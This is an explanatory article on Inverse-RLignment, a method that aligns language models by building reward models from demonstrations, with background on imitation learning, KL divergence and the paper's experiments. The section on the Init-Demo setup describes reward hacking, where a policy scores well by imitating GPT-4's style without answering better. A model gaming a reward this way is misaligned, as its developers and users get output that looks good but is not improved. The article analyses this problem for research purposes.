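# Inverse-RLignment: aligning language models from demonstrations with inverse reinforcement learning

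## Learning from demonstrations before the paper, to March 2024

Inverse-RLignment is a method for aligning large language models, which means training them to answer as their users intend. Hao Sun and Mihaela van der Schaar, at the University of Cambridge, proposed it in *InverseRLignment* (May 2024) and revised the paper in January 2025. The method needs only demonstrations, which are prompts paired with example answers written by people or by a stronger model. It uses them to build a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then uses the scores to improve the language model beyond what copying the examples achieves. Sun and van der Schaar call the wider task Alignment from Demonstrations (AfD).

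Developers already used demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the standard method, which trains a model to give the example answers a high probability, token by token. They also built reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but they used people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The idea of learning a reward from examples alone comes from robotics and control, and it is older than large language models.

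### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning usually describes step-by-step processes like this as Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions, a rule for how an action changes the state, and a reward. In Sun and van der Schaar's version for text, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The language model is the policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability.

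Their example starts from the state "The color of the sky", with room for two more tokens. The policy assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and one token is drawn. If that token is "is", the next state must be "The color of the sky is". If the next draw is "blue", the text is full and the process stops. In general, the process stops at an end-of-text token or a length limit.

This setting is unusually easy in one respect, because appending a token has a single, known result, whereas a robot's designers often don't know exactly what a motor command will do. A developer can therefore generate as many complete answers as the computing budget allows and examine the states the policy reaches.

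The hard part is defining the reward. People judge complete answers, so the reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals a score r for the finished text. Nobody can write down r for a quality like helpfulness. A later review, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), describes text generation as a decision process whose reward is missing and has to come from data.

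One formula from this set-up matters later. Write x for the prompt, y for the whole answer, sₜ for the state at step t and aₜ for the token chosen there. The probability of the whole answer under policy π is the product of the token probabilities:

d^π(y|x) = π(a₀|s₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · … · π(a_T|s_T)

### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

The simplest way to learn without a reward is behaviour cloning, which copies the expert. It splits each demonstration into pairs of a state and the action the expert took there, then trains a classifier to predict the action from the state. SFT is behaviour cloning in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Given the question "What is the color of the sky?" and the demonstrated answer "The color of the sky is blue", the model learns to predict "The" from the question alone, "color" from the question plus "The", and so on.

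During training, the model sees only states that the expert reached. Once it writes on its own, a wrong token puts it in a state that may look like nothing in the data, where further mistakes are more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if the cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε on the expert's own states, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The limit grows with T² because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and, in the worst case, spoils all the steps that follow.

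No better general bound exists, because in some problems the total error does grow with T². Ross and colleagues cite an example from sequence prediction, which is similar to generating text. A model that errs once in a thousand steps when given the correct history would make 0.1 mistakes on average over 100 steps if its errors stayed independent. When it has to build on its own outputs, as in the example, the formula gives about 4.7.

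Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act and then asks the expert what it should have done in the states it reached. The learner retrains on all the corrections gathered so far, then repeats the process. If a policy has error rate ε on its own states, the bound becomes uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss when the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, u stays small and the loss grows only linearly with T, but if a mistake is irreversible, u can also grow with T and the advantage disappears.

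It is less clear how far the contrast between T² and T carries over to language models. Sampling the model's own half-finished answers is easy, but getting an expert to correct them is harder, and a fixed set of demonstrations contains no such corrections. Sun and van der Schaar acknowledge that the linear bound assumes active access to the expert. So the theory gives a good reason to train a model on its own text, but the data that AfD allows isn't enough to guarantee the linear bound.

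### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes good behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, the reverse of the usual problem of finding good behaviour for a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave early algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They also identified its basic weakness, which they called degeneracy, that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since every policy is then equally good. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from other, worse ones. The ambiguity never fully goes away, so any reward learned from demonstrations depends on some extra assumption like this heuristic.

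Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can be useful even when the aim is only to act like the expert. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that IRL ranks entire courses of action, so it avoids the compounding errors of methods that fit one step at a time. But many IRL algorithms require an extremely large amount of computation because they have to solve a full reinforcement learning problem every time they adjust the reward.

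Ho and Ermon's own algorithm, GAIL, skips the separate search for a reward and alternates between training two networks. A classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the policy's. The policy then takes a reinforcement learning step towards behaviour that the discriminator attributes to the expert. If D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a pair came from the policy, this step lowers the expected value of log D. Ho and Ermon show that the ideal version of this procedure minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between how often the expert and the policy visit each state-action pair.

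"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested its method, GAIL, on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, behaviour cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data tested. Behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on a reaching task. GAIL also required a lot of practice in the simulator, about as much as it had taken to train the experts from the true reward.

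Strictly speaking, GAIL is an imitation method that is only related to IRL. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, notes that GAIL does not recover the reward function. Once the policy matches the expert, even the best possible discriminator can do no better than chance at telling them apart, so it gives everything the same score, which cannot be used for further improvement.

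Adversarial imitation was applied to text well before 2024. *TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2020; published at AAAI 2021) used the language model GPT-2 as the policy and another pretrained network, RoBERTa, as the discriminator. The discriminator compared a human-written text with a generated one for the same prompt, and its output served as a single reward for the whole sequence. Earlier attempts at adversarial text generation had mostly done worse than ordinary likelihood training, and training was unstable, so Wu and colleagues took several measures to help, including training the model with supervision first and adding human texts, each assigned a fixed reward, to the reinforcement learning data.

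Human raters compared TextGAIL's outputs with those of GPT-2 after plain supervised training. They preferred TextGAIL by 59.6% to 34.6% for writing a sentence from given concepts, and by 60.5% to 23.4% for ending a short story. On two tasks without a prompt, there was no significant difference. Outputs in the two tasks where raters preferred TextGAIL averaged only around 11 words, and Wu and colleagues suspected that longer texts weakened the discriminator's signal. It is therefore unclear whether the approach would work for chatbot answers several paragraphs long. Still, TextGAIL showed that a reward built from demonstrations could outperform likelihood training on the same demonstrations, years before anyone framed this as alignment.

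### The standard pipeline, 2022 to 2024

Instead, the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models became the standard. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The recipe starts with SFT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors rank several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learns to predict the rankings. Finally, the SFT model generates answers to about 31,000 further prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the model so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

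To turn comparisons into scores, developers typically use the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons and which also underlies chess ratings. It assumes that every answer has a score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ depends only on the difference:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

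Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible under the reward model, which means minimizing the average of −log σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ). During reinforcement learning, developers usually also penalize the policy for drifting far from a reference model, such as the SFT model.

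Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023. It trains the policy directly on preference pairs, using a classification loss that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Sun and van der Schaar explain in their review that the reward is implicit in the policy's probabilities, so DPO does not require fitting a separate reward model or sampling answers during training.

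Contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of demonstrations from the benefit of preferences, because GPT-3 was trained on neither. InstructGPT also won about 73% of comparisons against the SFT baseline, so preferences evidently added a lot to what SFT had extracted from the demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues had no reason to ask whether some other method could have extracted more from the same demonstrations.

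Sun and van der Schaar turned to demonstrations partly because they distrust preference data. They cite noisy labels, the cost of annotation, and the privacy problem of showing, say, medical records to outside annotators. They also doubt that the Bradley-Terry model, which can rate chess players from game results, suits RLHF. Chess has few players and many games, so ratings stabilize. In RLHF, nearly every answer is a new player, so there are about as many players as games. The prompts also come from such different domains that scoring all the answers on one scale resembles giving players a joint rating for chess, Go and poker.

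### Forward and reverse KL divergence

To say how well a model imitates a demonstrator, one needs a measure of the gap between two probability distributions. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q over answers,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, but its value can depend on which one comes first. Forward KL puts the demonstrator first, so it averages over the demonstrator's answers and penalizes the model for giving too little probability to any of them. Reverse KL puts the model first, so it averages over the model's answers and penalizes those the demonstrator would rarely give.

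If a demonstrator gives two good answers, A and B, equally often and never gives a bad one, a model that copies this exactly has zero divergence in both directions. A more limited model might have to choose between giving both good answers along with some bad ones and giving only A.

| Model | Answer A | Answer B | Bad answers | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | infinite |
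| Settled on A | 100% | 0% | 0% | infinite | 0.69 |

Forward KL is infinite for a model that never gives B, so it favours the spread-out model, which is called mass-covering behaviour. Reverse KL favours the model that settles on A, which is called mode-seeking behaviour. The infinities come from the zeros in the example, but reverse KL can favour the model that settles on A even without an infinite value. If the demonstrator gives a bad answer once in a thousand times and splits the rest evenly between A and B, the spread-out model's reverse KL drops to 0.88, still worse than the 0.69 for the model that settles on A.

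Mode-seeking is appealing for a chatbot because a user who gets one good answer doesn't need a second. It also makes answers less varied, and variety matters more in some uses than in others.

### Sun's note of March 2024

Two months before the paper on Inverse-RLignment, Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put these pieces together. The main result concerns what SFT is really minimizing. Write d^β(y|x) for the probability that the demonstrator gives the whole answer y, and d^π(y|x) for the model's. The forward KL divergence between them is

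KL(d^β‖d^π) = E[ log d^β(y|x) ] − E[ log d^π(y|x) ]

where E is an average over the demonstrator's answers. Training the model cannot change the first term, which depends only on the demonstrator. Minimizing the divergence therefore means maximizing the second average, E[ log d^π(y|x) ]. The probability of a whole answer is a product over tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

E[ log d^π(y|x) ] = E[ log π(a₀|s₀) + log π(a₁|s₁) + … + log π(a_T|s_T) ]

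When the demonstration dataset replaces the demonstrator, the right-hand side is the SFT objective. Predicting demonstrated tokens one at a time is therefore the same task as matching the demonstrator's distribution over whole answers, when the match is measured by forward KL.

This is an instance of the textbook fact that maximum likelihood minimizes forward KL. It places SFT in the same family as the adversarial methods, which differ in the divergence they minimize. It also offers an explanation for why SFT models tend to spread their probability widely. The equivalence doesn't solve the problem of compounding errors, because the average is still taken over the demonstrator's answers and the model never trains on its own text.

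Sun also derives a variant that matches state-action pairs instead of whole answers. The result is SFT with a weight on each token, (K − k)/K for the token at position k of an answer of length K. In a 100-token answer, the tenth token would count nine times as much as the ninetieth. Sun interprets this weighting as a guard against compounding errors, which makes sense because an early error can affect more of the answer.

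Sun concludes from the mass-covering property that SFT suits closed-ended tasks, which have few acceptable answers, and that adversarial methods suit open-ended ones, especially when demonstrations are scarce. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on citations to earlier work, mostly outside language-model alignment. Sun also overstates the value of demonstrations by describing them as always of much higher quality than preferences. In their more balanced 2025 review, Sun and van der Schaar acknowledge that asking users for ideal answers at scale is prohibitively expensive, and that people tend to be better at choosing between answers than at writing them.

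A footnote on the first page describes the note as preliminary and a work in progress. It has no experiments, despite the empirical evidence promised in its introduction. The note contains a reverse-KL objective for language models, with a discriminator to supply the demonstrator's unknown probabilities. This is the part that the May paper turned into a reward.

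## How the method turns demonstrations into a reward, May 2024

In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) criticise preference data on four grounds: noise, cost, modelling assumptions and privacy. They say the data is noisy partly because both answers in a pair usually come from the same model and can be hard to tell apart. It is expensive because preference learning works best when annotators keep judging new answers as the model changes.

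Inverse-RLignment repeats the claim from Sun's March note that demonstrations are always of higher quality, but it includes no experiment to test this. Demonstrations can be noisy too, since a tired expert can write a poor answer as easily as a tired annotator can choose one. The paper is more cautious elsewhere. It calls demonstrations "typically" better, warns that they carry the biases of their sources, and leaves the effect of data quality to future work.

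Whether demonstrations are cheaper and more private than preference data depends on who writes them. Medical records may already contain a doctor's diagnosis, and customer-service logs contain the replies of expert staff. Demonstrations like these cost little extra and can stay on their owner's computers. In the paper's experiments, however, GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations by completing chat logs that the researchers sent to OpenAI, which gives up the privacy advantage. A developer willing to send data to OpenAI could also ask GPT-4 which of two answers is better, to collect preferences without human annotators.

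The complaint about modelling assumptions has some merit, but Sun and van der Schaar also suggest a partial fix, which is to divide the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a learned term for how hard the answers are to judge. Standard practice fixes this term at 1. Their own method avoids Bradley-Terry but assumes instead that fine-tuning on the demonstrations made the model better. The complaints are a good reason to want another method where expert answers already exist, but they don't establish that demonstrations are the better data in general.

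### From reverse KL to a classifier

SFT minimizes the forward KL divergence. The new method starts from the reverse KL, which averages over the model's own answers:

KL(d^π‖d^β) = E_π[ log d^π(y|x) − log d^β(y|x) ]

Minimizing this is the same as maximizing E_π[ log d^β(y|x) − log d^π(y|x) ]. (The paper swaps the two terms at this step, but its later formulas have the right sign.) The maximization has the form of a reinforcement learning problem, with the difference between the two logarithms as the reward, so the model learns from text it generates itself.

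Nobody knows d^β, the demonstrator's probability of giving a particular answer. A developer can calculate the model's equivalent, d^π, by multiplying its token probabilities, but a human expert has no token probabilities to multiply. A dataset with one answer per prompt also doesn't directly show how likely the demonstrator was to give any other answer.

A classifier gets around this problem. Let D(y|x) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that answer y came from the demonstrator and not from the model. (The D in GAIL was the reverse, the probability that the policy was the source.) Training maximizes

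E_β[ log D(y|x) ] + E_π[ log(1 − D(y|x)) ]

Any single answer y contributes d^β log D + d^π log(1 − D) to this total. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives d^β/D = d^π/(1 − D), so the ideal discriminator is

D*(y|x) = d^β(y|x) / ( d^β(y|x) + d^π(y|x) )

Dividing D* by 1 − D* cancels the denominators and leaves d^β/d^π. Taking logarithms,

log D* − log(1 − D*) = log d^β(y|x) − log d^π(y|x)

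The right-hand side is the score that the reverse KL requires. If the demonstrator is nine times as likely as the model to give an answer, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.9 and the reward is log 9, or about 2.20. If both are equally likely to give an answer, its reward is zero.

The reward is also easy to compute. A neural classifier produces an unrestricted number z and converts it to a probability with D = σ(z). Substituting this into the reward, log D − log(1 − D), gives z. The reward is therefore the classifier's raw output, so a network trained only to classify text by its source can serve as a reward model.

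### Why the reward stays fixed

The ideal discriminator depends on the current policy, so it goes out of date as soon as the policy improves. Adversarial methods therefore retrain the policy and the discriminator in turn. Sun and van der Schaar instead train the discriminator once and keep optimizing the policy against it, because adversarial training is unstable and computationally demanding. They call this extrapolating the reward, because it relies on the reward model to recognize answers better than those it was trained on. They leave testing adversarial training to future work, citing their limited computing power.

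The idea comes from robotics and games. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a network to give higher total reward to the higher-ranked demonstration in each pair, using the same kind of loss as a preference reward model. It then trains a new policy using the fixed network as its reward. The policy beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games and more than doubled its score in four of them. In the eighth, Hero, the policy scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

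T-REX learns from ranked demonstrations, whereas AfD supplies only unranked ones. Sun and van der Schaar get a ranking by assuming that the SFT model's answers are better than the initial model's. Brown and colleagues tested a similar assumption on simulated robots. They ranked demonstrations only by how long the agent producing them had been training, and mostly got results comparable to those from the true ranking. In a separate test on a hopping robot, T-REX tolerated about 15% of pairs being in the wrong order. This is encouraging, since an SFT model won't give the better answer every time. But the robots were trained on the true reward, so they could be expected to improve over time, whereas an SFT model is trained to imitate, and its ranking has only two levels.

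D-REX, a follow-up method, also creates its own ranking. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) cloned the demonstrator and ranked the clone above copies of itself with increasing amounts of random noise in their actions. Features that become rarer as noise increases probably matter for the task, and those that stay equally common can be ignored. The same logic applies to comparing an SFT model with its initial model.

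They also proved that a learner is guaranteed to beat its demonstrator if the demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible performance is larger than the combined error from the learned reward and imperfect optimization. A demonstrator who is already close to the best leaves little room for these errors. The reward error is measured where it is largest, which may be outside the data. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticizes both T-REX and D-REX for optimizing a fixed reward, which can mislead an agent in states that the demonstrations never reached.

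Fixing the discriminator also changes the objective. Suppose that it learned to separate demonstrations from the initial model π₀. Maximizing its ideal output then means maximizing

KL(π‖π₀) − KL(π‖d^β)

The second term is the intended reverse KL, but the first also rewards the policy for moving away from the initial model. Minimizing the reverse KL alone would make the policy match the demonstrator. With the additional term, the policy can move beyond the demonstrator, and its answers may be better than the demonstrator's or only stranger.

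Sun and van der Schaar derive the reward z from reverse KL. Starting from the Jensen-Shannon divergence would have given log(1 + e^z), which always rises with z and so ranks answers in the same order. Best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, would choose the same answer under either reward. Success with a fixed discriminator and best-of-N is therefore not evidence for reverse KL in particular.

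### Quality or source

In the setup Sun and van der Schaar call Init-Demo, the discriminator trains on demonstrations as positive examples and the initial model's answers as negative ones. This can lead to reward hacking, because GPT-4's demonstrations differ from a small model's answers in many ways besides quality, such as verb choice and formatting. If the discriminator uses these differences to identify the source, a policy can earn a high reward by sounding like GPT-4 without answering any better.

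Later work by a different group, led by Mingjie Sun, found that a text's source is very easy to identify. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five well-known chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. When they removed special characters and shuffled the words, a classifier still reached 88.9%, so word choice alone is enough to identify the source of most texts. The chatbots were all strong models, so a large difference in quality is an unlikely explanation.

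Sun and van der Schaar considered two alternatives. One, SFT-Demo, keeps the demonstrations as positives and uses the SFT model's answers as negatives. This choice follows from the reverse-KL derivation when the policy starts as the SFT model. But they expected it to be even worse than Init-Demo, because the SFT model's answers are closer in quality to the demonstrations than the initial model's are, so style makes up more of the difference.

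Inverse-RLignment recommends Init-SFT, which trains the classifier on the SFT model's answers as positives and the initial model's answers as negatives, without using the demonstrations themselves. Because the SFT model is a fine-tuned version of the initial model, their answers should be similar in most ways, and the remaining differences should mainly reflect what the SFT model learned from the demonstrations.

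An invented example shows how this can work. Suppose answers have only two traits, being good and being in the demonstrator's style, and that these occur independently with the following chances:

| Source | Good answer | Demonstrator's style |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 20% | 1% |
| SFT model | 60% | 2% |
| Demonstrations | 90% | 95% |

A bad answer in the demonstrator's style has a probability of 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 among the demonstrations and 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 from the initial model. An ideal Init-Demo discriminator therefore scores it at log(0.095/0.008), or 2.47. The other scores follow in the same way:

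| Reward model | Positives | Negatives | Bad answer, demonstrator's style | Good answer, model's own style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Init-Demo | Demonstrations | Initial model | 2.47 | −1.48 |
| SFT-Demo | Demonstrations | SFT model | 2.47 | −2.57 |
| Init-SFT | SFT model | Initial model | 0.00 | 1.09 |

Init-Demo and SFT-Demo both score the bad answer higher than the good one, SFT-Demo by a wider margin. Only Init-SFT scores the good answer higher. It still rewards style somewhat, but quality counts for more because SFT changed quality much more than style in this example.

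The method is vulnerable if SFT also teaches the model the demonstrator's style. If SFT had raised the chance of that style to 20% instead of 2%, Init-SFT would give the bad answer a reward of 2.30 and the good one 0.89. The bad answer scores higher once the chance passes about 6%. Sun and van der Schaar illustrate their argument with a diagram in which SFT moves the model towards higher quality but no closer to the demonstrator in other respects.

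Real fine-tuning seems to be less selective. Mingjie Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one base model on answers from Llama and, separately, on answers from Gemma. A classifier could then tell the two fine-tuned versions apart with 98.9% accuracy, so SFT had passed on traits of each teacher model. A classifier could also tell the base version of a Qwen model from its instruction-tuned version with 96.8% accuracy. Init-SFT therefore reduces the source problem only to the extent that SFT teaches quality faster than style. Another possible solution is to restrict what the classifier can use. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) does this by giving it only a small set of features of each response.

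### The algorithm

The revised paper sets out the full procedure as Algorithm 1, which has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the initial model on the demonstrations to get the SFT model.
2. For every prompt in the dataset, generate one answer with the initial model and one with the SFT model.
3. Train a classifier to tell the SFT model's answers from the initial model's, and take its raw output as the reward.
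4. Improve the language model against this reward, either with PPO or by sampling several answers and keeping those that score well.

The method uses the demonstrations only in the first step. The rest of the procedure resembles RLHF, except that the reward model's labels record which model wrote each answer. These labels are free and always identify the source correctly, but they reflect the quality of the answers only to the extent that SFT improved them.

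### The log-ratio reward

The January 2025 revision adds a version that needs no classifier. With Init-SFT data, both sources are language models whose probabilities the developer can calculate. The ideal discriminator is π_SFT/(π_SFT + π₀), and the reward becomes

r(x,y) = log π_SFT(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)

This log-ratio reward is positive for answers that SFT made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. Maximizing this reward minus the KL divergence from π₀ would produce exactly π_SFT. In inverse reinforcement learning terms, the log-ratio is therefore a reward that explains the SFT model's behaviour.

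Sun and van der Schaar note that calculating the log-ratio takes more memory, because it requires loading two or three language models at once, while a discriminator can be a small addition to a single model. They see the log-ratio as the better option when the models are small.

To see what optimizing this reward does, suppose that training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, β times KL(π‖π_SFT), for drifting from the SFT model. For any reward r, the best policy is proportional to π_SFT · exp(r/β). Substituting the log-ratio gives

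π(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) · ( π_SFT(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )^(1/β)

At β = 1, this repeats the change that SFT made, and at β = 0.5 it repeats the change twice. In the invented example, SFT raised the chance of a good answer from 20% to 60%, which multiplied the odds by six, from 1:4 to 3:2. Considering quality alone, β = 1 multiplies the odds by six again, to 9:1, or 90%, which equals the demonstrator's rate. β = 0.5 multiplies them by six once more, to 54:1, or 98%, which is better than the demonstrator's rate.

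The penalty is essential because without it, the best policy would always give the single answer with the highest ratio, however rare that answer is. An answer with a one-in-a-trillion chance under the initial model and a one-in-a-billion chance under the SFT model scores 6.9, far above anything in the example. Best-of-N protects against this in a similar way, since the SFT model would almost never generate such an answer.

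This reward comes entirely from the two models. It contains no further information about the demonstrator and no check on whether SFT's changes were improvements, so optimization amplifies SFT's mistakes along with its successes. If SFT had doubled the rate of false claims from 5% to 10%, the policy at β = 1 would make them about 19% of the time, assuming false claims are independent of the other traits. A trained discriminator approximates the same ratio from samples, so it has the same limitation and adds its own errors.

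*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reports that alignment training changes a model's choices at only a small fraction of positions, mainly in stylistic tokens such as transitional words and safety disclaimers. If SFT has the same effect here, those tokens would account for much of the reward, because the log-ratio for an answer is a sum over its tokens, and tokens to which both models give similar probabilities add almost nothing. This isn't always a fault, since a disclaimer can be part of a safe answer, and an early token can determine whether the model refuses a request.

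How much the emphasis on style matters therefore depends on the goal. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers became fluent and confident but remained weak on facts. They also became significantly less toxic. A reward built from such a change could push a model further towards harmless answers but would do little to improve factual accuracy.

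## What the experiments found and how the paper was received, to January 2025

Sun and van der Schaar tested their method on two tasks from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 public dataset of conversations between people and language models. The Harmless task has prompts that invite a harmful answer, and the Helpful task has ordinary requests for help. The models they trained were small even for 2024, and one, GPT-2, was five years old. The scores show how the methods compared at that scale and have little bearing on what a current model would score.

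### The set-up

HH-RLHF contains human preferences but no expert answers, so GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations. It answered 42,700 of the 43,800 Helpful training prompts. On Harmless, OpenAI's content filter blocked many requests, and GPT-4 answered only 25,600 of 42,500 prompts. The missing 40% are presumably the most harmful ones. Each task has about 2,300 test prompts.

Sun and van der Schaar trained GPT-2 on the Harmless task and Gemma 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, on the Helpful task. Within each task, they used the same untuned training settings for every method. They capped answers at 48 tokens on Harmless and 128 on Helpful, the average lengths of the demonstrations. The caps prevent a method from winning just by producing longer answers, but they also limit the Harmless results to answers of a sentence or two.

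No people graded the answers. The first grader was a golden reward model, a separate public model that scores each answer. For Harmless, it was a larger version of GPT-2 trained on HH-RLHF's harmlessness preferences. Its model card, Hugging Face's *gpt2 large harmless reward model*, reports 73.7% accuracy on test data, so its preference differs from the human label about a quarter of the time. For Helpful, the grader was a version of Gemma 2B trained on about 250,000 preference pairs. These included 115,547 pairs from HH-RLHF and 62,793 from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers, according to Hugging Face's *Reward Model Overview*.

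The paper thus measures its success using preference data, which it criticizes. This doesn't favour its own method, because the golden reward models learned largely from the same human preferences as the rival reward model in the experiments. If anything, they should favour the rival.

The second evaluator was GPT-4, which had to choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, then judged them again in the opposite order. An answer won only if GPT-4 chose it both times, and every other result counted as a tie. Since the instructions did not let GPT-4 call a tie, each tie means its choice changed with the order of the answers.

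### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

The first experiment compared four ways to train a model in a single stage. Two used SFT, one on GPT-4's demonstrations and the other on the answers that people preferred in HH-RLHF. The other two used DPO, one on the HH-RLHF preference pairs and the other on pairs with each demonstration as the preferred answer and the initial model's answer as the rejected one.

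Demonstrations did better in both comparisons. DPO scored higher on both tasks with the demonstration pairs than with the human preference pairs, and SFT on the preferred answers hardly improved the model. But GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, while older and weaker models wrote the answers in HH-RLHF. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the advantage came from using demonstrations and how much came from learning from GPT-4.

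On the Harmless task, SFT on the demonstrations scored 1.785 on the golden reward model, higher than the demonstrations' 1.704. On Helpful, SFT scored lower than the demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar think this supports an idea Sun had raised in his March note, that SFT suits tasks with few acceptable answers, such as declining a harmful request. They may be right, but the two tasks also used different models, golden reward models and length limits, any of which might explain the difference.

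The claim that SFT beat its demonstrator is also weak. If the golden scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, as is usual for reward models, a lead of 0.081 gives the better answer a 52% chance of being preferred. Sun and van der Schaar say in a footnote that GPT-4 declined some of the harmful test prompts, but they don't explain how they scored those cases. Counting missing or filtered replies as answers could have lowered GPT-4's average, while leaving them out would mean that GPT-4 and GPT-2 faced different prompts.

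### Choosing answers with the reward

The next experiment tested the reward models. Each one chose among the SFT model's answers by best-of-N, and the golden reward model scored the choices. This makes for a clean comparison because all the reward models choose from answers by the same language model, and no reinforcement learning run can go wrong. These are the average golden scores on Harmless:

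| Reward model used to choose | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 1.926 | 2.282 | 2.383 |
| Init-SFT | 1.901 | 2.171 | 2.333 |
| Trained on human preferences | 1.856 | 2.020 | 2.058 |
| Init-Demo | 1.691 | 1.506 | 1.330 |
| SFT-Demo | 1.664 | 1.420 | 1.306 |

The scores of Init-Demo and SFT-Demo fall as N grows, so these two reward models reliably choose worse answers when they have more to choose from. A model that had learned nothing would choose at random, and its score would stay level. One would expect the decline if the two models reward resemblance to GPT-4 at the expense of quality. This is the paper's strongest result, because it confirms a prediction that Sun and van der Schaar derived from their argument about source and quality. They also predicted that SFT-Demo would do worse than Init-Demo, and it did at every N, but by less than the margins of error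 they report.

Init-Demo failed, although DPO succeeded on the same kind of pairs. A model trained with DPO can learn everything that distinguishes the demonstrations, including their quality. In best-of-N, the classifier can only choose among candidates the SFT model has already written, and it chooses largely by style.

Init-SFT's score rises from 1.901 to 2.333, 0.55 above the SFT model's own score. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of 0.55 means a 63% chance of being preferred. Init-SFT also beats the reward model trained on human preferences, which stops improving at around N = 30. This is more impressive because the golden reward model learned from the same human preferences as the one Init-SFT beat.

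But Init-SFT also had an advantage, because it was trained and tested on answers from the same SFT model, a fine-tuned GPT-2. The other reward model was trained on preferences between answers from Anthropic's models, then tested on the SFT model's answers. A fairer comparison would have used new preferences between the SFT model's answers, at extra cost. The result therefore shows that Init-SFT can beat a reward model trained on an off-the-shelf preference dataset. That is useful to a developer who can't afford annotation, but the result doesn't show that preferences are a worse source of reward.

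The log-ratio reward, which Sun and van der Schaar tested only on Harmless, scores slightly higher than Init-SFT at every N. At N = 50 it leads by 0.050, which is less than the reported margin for either the log-ratio (0.061) or Init-SFT (0.122). The two are therefore hard to tell apart, and the theory predicts similar scores.

### GPT-4's verdicts

GPT-4 compared the answers chosen by Init-SFT with those chosen by the preference-trained reward model, and compared both with the SFT model's answers:

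| Task | Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Init-SFT against preference-trained | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Harmless | Init-SFT against SFT model | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmless | Preference-trained against SFT model | 48.6% | 26.0% | 25.4% |
| Helpful | Init-SFT against preference-trained | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |
| Helpful | Init-SFT against SFT model | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
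| Helpful | Preference-trained against SFT model | 94.3% | 3.6% | 2.1% |

Both reward models improved on the SFT model, especially on Helpful. Leaving out ties, Sun and van der Schaar's Init-SFT reward won 65% of the Harmless comparisons with the preference-trained reward and 45% of the Helpful ones. The gap on Helpful is probably not due to chance, since it is about 2.3 times its standard error if the uncertainties printed with the percentages are standard errors. Sun and van der Schaar conclude that their reward "matches" the preference-trained one, but it would be more accurate to say that it did better on Harmless and slightly worse on Helpful, which is closer to what most people use a chatbot for.

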